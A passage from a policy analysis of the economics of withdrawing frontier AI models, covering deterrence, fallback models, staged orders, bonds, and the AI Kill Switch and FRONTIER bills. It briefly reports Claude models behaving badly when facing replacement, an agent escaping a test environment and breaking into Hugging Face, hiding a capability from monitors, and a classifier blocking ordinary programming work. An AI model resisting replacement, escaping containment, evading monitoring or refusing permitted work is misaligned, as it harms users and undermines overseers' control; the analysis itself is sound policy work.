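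Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while raising the penalty can cost almost nothing. An agency with few staff might be tempted to investigate rarely and punish very harshly, but Becker noted that judges or juries "may be unwilling to convict" if punishments are very high. Andreoni (1991) built this reluctance into the theory in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. When courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so always imposing the maximum could encourage crime.

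Historical evidence supports this. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines trials at London's Old Bailey up to 1871. During that period Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts. Juries convicted more often when punishments became milder. Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that police, prosecutors and judges may also be less willing to carry out a policy they think too harsh.

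Removing a model also hurts its users, which gives a regulator another reason to hold back. Suppose removal becomes less likely as the model becomes more valuable. The figures in the following example are invented, and each percentage is the chance that the regulator both discovers the breach and imposes the penalty.

| What the developer could lose | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
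| A model worth $1 billion | 80% | $0.8 billion |
| A model worth $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| A model worth $10 billion | 4% | $0.4 billion |
| A fine of $1.8 billion | 60% | $1.08 billion |

If safeguards cost $500 million and eliminated the risk, the developer would buy them for the $2 billion model but not for the $10 billion one. The fine would deter it more than the threat to any of the three models. The threat to the largest model would deter it as much as the fine only if the developer put the chance of removal at 10.8 percent.

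The developer's expected loss is p(V) × V, where V is what it would lose if the model were removed and p(V) is the chance of removal. The expected loss grows with V only as long as p(V) falls by a smaller factor than V rises. When V doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, the chance of removal falls by less than half, so the threat gets stronger. When V rises fivefold from $2 billion to $10 billion, the chance falls to less than a twelfth of its earlier level, so the threat gets much weaker.

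Becker's distinction between fines and other punishments helps explain why a fine might be more likely than removal. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, whereas imprisonment also costs taxpayers money. Removing a model is more like imprisonment, since in the earlier tally for one model, the net loss exceeded the developer's own loss under every order. The $1.8 billion fine is also possible under existing law, since the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would reach that amount for a company with $60 billion in yearly sales.

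The 4 percent chance of removal is the weakest part of the example because it depends on the assumption that a model worth more to its developer is also harder for the public to replace. If competitors offered something nearly as good, a regulator might be as willing to remove the $10 billion model as the $2 billion one, and a 50 percent chance of removal would make the expected loss $5 billion. The example shows how a threat could weaken as models become more valuable, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

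A developer may also fear a huge loss more than the expected loss suggests. Suppose its total wealth is $12 billion, including the $10 billion model, and that it considers each halving of its wealth equally bad. It would then pay up to about $830 million to avoid a 4 percent chance of losing the model, about twice the expected loss. But it would pay about $1.1 billion to avoid a 60 percent chance of the fine, so the fine still deters more.

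### Penalties that do not increase with the offence

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, reprinted from 1970, points out that an extreme penalty for minor offences removes what he calls marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages a worse offence. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has already committed an assault faces no further penalty for murder. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000.

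If the "no bad bytes" rule condemns a model for one unlawful blog post, a developer that has already used a few such posts faces no greater penalty under the rule for adding a library of pirated books. It might still hesitate because, as Stigler notes, authorities put more effort into finding larger offences, and because the books' authors could sue for damages.

A uniform penalty can also encourage concealment. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous fault after release and expects a 50 percent chance of losing the model if it tells the regulator. If it says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else finds the fault, in which case the regulator would certainly remove the model. The developer is therefore more likely to keep the model by staying quiet. If the regulator instead only suspended models when developers reported faults, and reserved permanent withdrawal for concealed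 faults, reporting would be the better choice.

What deters a developer is the difference between its prospects if it is careless and if it is careful:

expected benefit of care = (chance of removal if careless − chance of removal if careful) × loss from removal

If a careless developer has a 40 percent chance of losing its model to an order and a careful one has a 5 percent chance, being careful protects 35 percent of the model's value. If the careful developer's chance is 38 percent, being careful protects only 2 percent, even though the threat to a careless developer is the same. Stigler similarly argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime by reducing the advantage of obeying the law.

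The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have made developers fear the government without making them more careful. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with officials and still lost both models, so developers may now think that being careful does little to reduce their chance of losing a model.

### Developers that could not pay for the harm

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court awards against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million could decide to build a nuclear plant that might cause billions in damage, because it could lose at most $100 million. Such companies engage in too many risky activities and take too little care in them.

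In Shavell's model, x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the harm it would cause. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. But a company whose assets, y, are less than ℓ pays at most y. If it cares only about average results, it will therefore minimise x + p(x)y and spend too little on precautions.

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in assets and a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Precautions costing $1 billion would halve that chance, saving the public $2.5 billion on average. But the developer can lose no more than its $50 billion, so the precautions would save it only $250 million on average, and it skips them. A negligence rule, under which careful companies owe nothing, would double the developer's saving to $500 million. Shavell finds that this rule generally gives stronger incentives for that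 reason, but here the incentive is still too weak.

Threatening to remove the model after such a disaster would add no deterrent, because the developer would already expect to lose everything. The threat has to apply before the accident, as a penalty for skipping the precautions. If the developer saw a 10 percent chance of losing a $10 billion model for skipping them, its expected loss would rise by $1 billion. Added to the existing $250 million, that makes $1.25 billion, which is enough to justify the precautions. At 4 percent, the total would be $650 million, and the developer would skip them.

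The largest developers can pay very large fines. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the company also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Shavell found that judgment-proof companies also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Insurance can make a company more careful if the insurer can check its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it can make the company less careful. An insurer can check that a factory has installed sprinklers much more easily than it can check that a developer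 has trained its model safely.

### Keeping useful models off the market

A threat can also be too strong. Becker shows that if enforcement costs nothing and the punishment is a fine, the fine should equal the harm. If the regulator catches only half of offenders, it should double the fine to keep the expected penalty the same, so a breach that does $100 million of harm should carry a $200 million fine. If the regulator instead removed a $10 billion model in half of these cases, the expected loss would be $5 billion. A developer could rationally spend billions to prevent $100 million of harm, or decide not to release the model.

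Becker counted an offender's gains as a benefit to society. Stigler objected, asking what evidence there was that society values the gains from murder or arson. His objection is much weaker for frontier models, because most of their uses are lawful and the public would also lose those uses if a model were destroyed or withdrawn.

The same threat can be too strong for minor breaches and too weak for serious ones. A 4 percent chance of losing a $10 billion model is an expected loss of $400 million. That is four times the harm from a breach that does $100 million of damage, but less than a seventh of the harm from one that does $3 billion.

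Developers could respond to an excessive threat by postponing a release, restricting access or making a model refuse more requests. After the June order, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked some ordinary programming work. A developer could also keep its best model for its own research, where an order to stop supplying customers would not affect it. The public would then lose the model's benefits but could still face some of its risks.

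### Whether a small chance of suspension matters

If a developer earns $600 million a month from a model after subtracting avoidable costs, an 18-day suspension would cost it about $360 million in earnings. If it sees a 5 percent chance of that suspension, its expected loss is only $18 million. Avoiding that loss would justify some extra testing, but not $500 million of safeguards.

A suspension costs a developer more when its lead over competitors is short. If the developer expects two months without a serious rival and hopes to win customers worth another $3 billion in that time, losing 18 days could cost it a further $900 million. The expected loss then rises to about $63 million. But a short lead also makes careful testing more expensive, because each day's delay before release gives up a day of the lead for certain. If a day's delay costs as much as a day's suspension, a 5 percent chance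 of an 18-day suspension justifies at most 0.9 days of delay, however long the lead is. A short lead therefore encourages safeguards that a developer can add without postponing the release, but does little to encourage those that take weeks.

The developer also doesn't know how long a suspension will last. Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would get Fable 5 back in 18 days. A 5 percent chance of losing a model for six months justifies about nine days of testing.

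Even a brief suspension can be expensive for a developer that is planning to sell shares. The day after the June order, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could reduce investors' interest in Anthropic's planned sale.

The threat of a suspension gives a developer more reason to spend on safeguards if the resulting fall in its value would last. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to sell $50 billion of new shares, and a suspension would reduce its share price by 5 percent. If the fall is temporary, the existing owners lose about $2.5 billion by selling the new shares too cheaply, and a 5 percent chance of this costs them $125 million on average. If the fall is permanent, they lose $50 billion, and the same chance costs them $2.5 billion on average, so only the permanent fall would justify spending $500 million on safeguards.

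Forecasts for Anthropic suggest the typical damage was small. When the government lifted the order, FutureSearch moved its median forecast for the share sale from December to November 2026, but moved its worst-case date from April 2028 into 2027. A company with $131 billion in the bank can wait for a better moment to sell. The threat would be much more serious for a developer that needed the money to pay its suppliers.

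### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it made public on 26 October, is the most direct evidence of what a frontier developer expects. Business Standard, reporting from an earlier copy, said the company named the June restrictions and warned that similar government actions could happen again and could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

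Anthropic presents this risk as depending on more than its own precautions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company is also still fighting the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A company with this history could easily doubt that better safeguards would protect its models.

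But the filing is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks another order is. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so companies have a legal reason to mention every one, and omitting an event that had already happened would have been strange. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, especially for government contractors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, made a similar point to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

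*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. The section covers everything from the company's governance to human extinction, so its length doesn't show how much Anthropic fears regulators. The reported warnings don't give a probability for another order or connect that risk to any particular safeguard.

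A developer might also be careful for reasons other than fear of losing money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company is willing to pay for safety, presumably to reassure investors. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to how Anthropic would behave without any threat of removal, and therefore to how much the threat changes its behavior.

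### Changes in release practice since June 2026

OpenAI has been more cautious with some models since the June order, limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 and later shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A few days after the order, cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that it would have a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours, which was far too optimistic.

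Neither decision clearly shows deterrence, because the government had requested the first and OpenAI attributed the second to its own test results. The models were also becoming better at hacking, which would have been a reason for more caution even without government action.

A comparison of how long developers tested similar models before and after June would be more informative, especially if it included companies that the American government could not easily reach. If testing increased only at American companies, that would suggest the order was the cause. Internal records could show whether managers discussed the risk of removal when they chose a release date. Even this evidence would miss some of the effect, because a developer that had always expected government intervention would have had no reason to change its plans in June.

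## What would make a withdrawal order more believable

A government could make its threat to withdraw a frontier model more believable by reducing the harm that withdrawal does to users, or by deciding in advance when it will act. Two bills before the US House of Representatives are partial attempts to do both. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

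Neither bill is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the first was still in committee, although Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reported that the Senate blocked a similar bill in September.

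| Design | What exists now | What the two House bills would add |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary government testing in the United States | Independent assessment of the largest developers |
| Fallback model | Developers' own practice, and planning duties for EU financial firms | Homeland Security must consider requiring one |
| Staged orders | EU power to restrict a model's supply | Slowing a model, disabling one capability, suspension, shutdown |
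| Triggers | Alerts from the EU's panel of independent experts | Defined incidents and referrals by independent assessors |
| Bonds, insurance, compensation | Used in other industries, such as mining and farming | Not included |
| Stored weights | Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of released models | Developers under a Kill Switch order must preserve the weights |

### Review before training or release

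If a regulator objects before training starts, no users lose access, because no one is using the model yet. This is also the only stage at which the training cost should affect the decision, and it favours stopping because the developer has not yet spent the money.

An early review could find some faults but not others. The training data exist before training starts, so an examiner could look for pirated books or medical records that the developer had no right to use. But nobody can test for a dangerous ability until the model has learned it. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold. That notice may come before training ends, but developers don't need permission to continue.

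The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary pre-release review in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. According to an analysis on Mondaq, taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses could attract national security scrutiny. By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was saying that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

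A compulsory wait would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the earlier tally for one model, using the previous version instead of the new one cost society $200 million a month, excluding switching costs. If every release had to wait a month and one model in twenty proved unsafe, the delays would cost $4 billion for each unsafe model caught. Withdrawing that model after release would cost $2.2 billion even without a previous version to fall back on. A compulsory wait is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents a lot of harm or if unsafe models are much more common than one in twenty. A review that runs alongside the developer's own testing would cost far less.

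Officials who have approved a model may also be reluctant to admit later that it is unsafe, though in June the US government acted against Fable 5 three days after a launch that officials had reportedly approved.

### Withdrawal plans and fallback models

A withdrawal plan would name an earlier model that customers could use instead and list the customers, such as hospitals, for whom an interruption would be dangerous, so the regulator could better predict the effects of its order. Without such a list, it might overestimate the damage, as American officials seem to have overestimated how much the failure of Continental Illinois would hurt the banks that had money in it.

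*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommended that developers arrange fallbacks for customers and write the possibility of restrictions into their contracts. In one example, a developer limits each customer's hourly requests but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance.

Developers already help customers switch when they retire a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, for example, recommends a replacement and offers help with the move. But a retirement allows time to prepare, and in June 2026 most Fable 5 customers had a fallback only because Anthropic was still running Opus 4.8.

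The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks and insurers to prepare exit strategies for outside computing services that support critical functions. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor. These rules can help a customer leave a supplier, but they do not require a developer to keep an older model running. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), from the AI software company Unless, advises all businesses to treat choosing a model as choosing a supplier, advice that may benefit the company.

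Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. A fallback could cost less than a model in full use, because the developer would need only enough capacity to keep the older model working and tested until a withdrawal freed the chips running the newer one.

Officials may still be afraid to rely on a plan that nobody has tried. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse and chose a hurried sale instead. AI developers could rehearse much more easily than banks, for example by moving a small share of customers to the older fallback model for a day. A rehearsal would not help if the fallback had the same fault as the model being withdrawn.

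### Staged orders

An authority could first make a developer disable the faulty capability, then bar new customers, and cut off everyone only if those steps failed. Most users would lose little from the first step. Barring new customers would stop the developer from making its model harder to remove by expanding its customer base during the investigation. The European Commission can probably do this already under its power to restrict a model's supply.

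O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: limits on particular users, on the number of requests, on capabilities and on uses, and a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act calls the same idea a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", but the department would only have to consider requiring one. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

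Developers need to build the necessary controls before they receive an order. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off everyone in June because it could not reliably restrict only foreign nationals. It also describes how OpenAI kept a limited release inside the United States. Checking a small group of partners is much easier than sorting millions of existing accounts.

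Bill Gates told NBC that the debate over kill switches "shows how nontechnical various people are", because AI systems cannot yet prevent people from shutting them down. Giella reported that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Anthropic's quick shutdown supports his point about switching a model off completely, but it also shows that a developer may lack the finer controls needed to carry out staged orders.

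Restricting a single capability can be difficult, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the choice between corrections as unsolved. It adds that changing or shutting down a model makes earlier experiments harder to repeat. Attackers may also find a way around a partial restriction while the regulator waits to see whether it works. It would help to set a deadline by which the developer must show that its fix works or face the next restriction.

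### Triggers and independent bodies

If a law sets out when an authority must act, officials have less opportunity to change their minds when a popular model is involved. The Kill Switch Act defines several kinds of incident, including unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Hiding a capability from a monitoring system also counts. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent risk of harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

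But both bills would permit an order without requiring one, so the time inconsistency problem would remain. An official could still decide that a model was too useful to suspend. A stronger rule would automatically suspend a model after a defined incident unless the official published reasons not to. This rule would sometimes suspend models that turned out to be harmless.

The proposed triggers would also miss many cases. A jailbreak that researchers discover before anyone is hurt, like the one behind the June order, is not an incident under the Kill Switch Act. The Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this requirement would exclude a new model such as Fable 5, though Homeland Security could change the definition by rule.

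Even the event that led to the bill might not qualify. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the model had escaped from a test environment before its release. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Act excludes structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others.

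The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Rep. Trahan's office says officials could raise the threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models could fall below it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, makes the related complaint that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the government could act only on much larger dangers.

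An independent body can make it harder for officials to ignore a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety continuously. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so an official who then did nothing could not later claim ignorance. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can already send the AI Office formal alerts about dangerous models, although the Commission decides what to do next.

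The American assessor would depend on the developer for its fees, much as Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. To limit this conflict, the bill would have the Commerce Department license the assessors and would require an annual report to Congress on their independence.

Once an authority acts, the penalty for defying it has to exceed what the developer would earn from defiance. The Kill Switch Act sets a maximum fine of $20 million a day. The developer in the earlier tally earned $600 million a month from its model, or about $20 million a day, so the maximum fine would only cancel out its earnings. A developer with higher earnings could profit from refusing unless a court stopped it.

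### Bonds, insurance and compensation

American coal companies must post a bond before they start mining, so that the state can pay to restore the land if they don't. An AI developer could post a similar bond before releasing a model, to compensate customers if an authority withdrew it. In the earlier tally, a three-month withdrawal with no previous version to fall back on cost customers $1.3 billion. If keeping that much money available cost 5 percent a year, the bond would cost the developer $65 million a year.

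The bond would only move money from the developer to its customers. It would not reduce the total loss from withdrawal, so it would not change the decision of a regulator that counted everyone's losses equally. But a regulator worried about complaints from hospitals and small businesses would find it easier to order a withdrawal, and the developer would have a reason to arrange a good fallback.

A large bond could keep smaller developers out of the market, leaving users with fewer substitutes. But a promise to pay without money set aside is much less reliable than a bond. Some American states let coal companies guarantee their clean-up costs based on their own financial strength, and three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such guarantees.

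Customers could buy insurance instead, and an insurer might charge less to those that had tested a backup. But one order would produce claims from all of a developer's customers at once, and three developers have most of the market. The policy would also have to explicitly cover losses from a government order.

Public compensation would help customers who did nothing wrong. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it orders destroyed during avian flu outbreaks, partly to encourage farmers to report infections early. Since December 2024, it has required some farms to pass a biosecurity audit before it pays them again. An AI scheme could pay only customers who had a working backup. Otherwise, it would reward customers for depending on one model, and taxpayers would bear part of the cost of the developer's mistake.

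### Sealed storage in place of deletion

Keeping the weights makes a withdrawal reversible, and storing them is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a "low-cost first step", and its reasons included the value of old models for research and some users' attachment to them. Tests had also found that some Claude models behaved badly when facing replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the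 full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Under this promise, Anthropic preserves the weights but can still use them. The Kill Switch Act would also require a developer to preserve the weights after an order, and would leave them in the developer's possession. To seal the weights, the developer could encrypt them and split the key with a court, so that neither could decrypt them alone. An inspector would still have trouble proving that the developer had kept no other copy, but deletion has the same problem.

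Thieves could also steal sealed weights, and a later government could order them unsealed. If the model was trained on unlawful data, the developer could hope to recover what it gained from that data. A court might then reasonably insist on deletion, unless the weights were needed as evidence.

### A serious flaw in a widely used model

In a hypothetical case, a model has a flaw that helps criminals break into computer networks and causes $500 million of harm a month. The developer needs three months to repair it, whether or not the model stays in service. The losses to customers, the developer and its competitors are taken from the earlier tally.

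The authority could also disable only the capability that the criminals use. Suppose this stops 80 percent of the harm and causes one-fifth of the losses that a full withdrawal with a fallback would cause.

| What the authority does | Customers lose | Developer loses | Competitors gain | Harm from the flaw | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
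| Withdraws the model, no fallback | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $900 million | $0 | $2.2 billion |
| Withdraws the model, fallback ready | $350 million | $450 million | $150 million | $0 | $650 million |
| Disables one capability for three months, fallback ready | $70 million | $90 million | $30 million | $300 million | $430 million |
| Disables it for one month, then withdraws the model for two, fallback ready | $270 million | $330 million | $110 million | $100 million | $590 million |

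The authority's threat to withdraw a flawed model isn't credible without a fallback, because withdrawal would do more damage than leaving the model in service. A fallback makes withdrawal clearly better than doing nothing. It reduces customers' losses by almost three-quarters, mainly because most of them no longer have to move to a competitor.

Staged orders add a smaller benefit. Disabling one capability is better than immediate withdrawal only if it stops more than about 65 percent of the harm. If it stopped half, the total loss would be $880 million.

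The developer's loss from an order also shrinks, which could weaken deterrence. Suppose the developer saw a 10 percent chance of withdrawal without a fallback and an 80 percent chance with one. Its expected loss would still double, from $180 million to $360 million. But if it expected the authority only to disable one capability, it could lose at most $90 million. The authority would then need to add a fine to keep the developer careful.

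### Misuse by governments

Officials have a reason to avoid pointless withdrawals if the withdrawals would disrupt many people's work. A good fallback and staged orders reduce that disruption, so they also make it easier for a government to punish a developer it dislikes. The government could disable one popular feature until the developer agreed to an unrelated demand, such as allowing military uses it had refused.

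The June order against Anthropic made this fear more concrete because the company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. The order drew widespread criticism, according to AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act includes several protections against misuse of these orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The threat would still be strong, because the two periods together last 135 days, more than a third of the roughly one year between a flagship model's release and its successor's, which is the usual gap.

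The Kill Switch Act protects developers less. It sets no expiry date for an order. A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request would not pause the order, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court.

The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might avoid the Act's limits by giving a different reason. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and officials could argue that export law still allowed an order on that ground.

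### Public weights and foreign developers

Of these designs, only review before release could prevent the spread of weights that a developer would otherwise publish. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that developers control, because restrictions on public models are "largely unenforceable".

A developer abroad may refuse to keep a fallback or seal its weights, and its own government may have different priorities. In China, for instance, a standards committee has adapted the country's procedure for natural disasters to AI, from preparation to recovery, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A bond might work better across borders, because a regulator could demand the money before letting the model into its market and would not need the developer's help later.

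Foreign customers also have to prepare for orders their own governments did not make. After the June order, leaders in Europe and Canada worried that American rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. An older model from the same American company is a risky fallback, because one order could cover both. These customers may be safer with a model whose weights they can download and run themselves, because a regulator would find it hard to withdraw.
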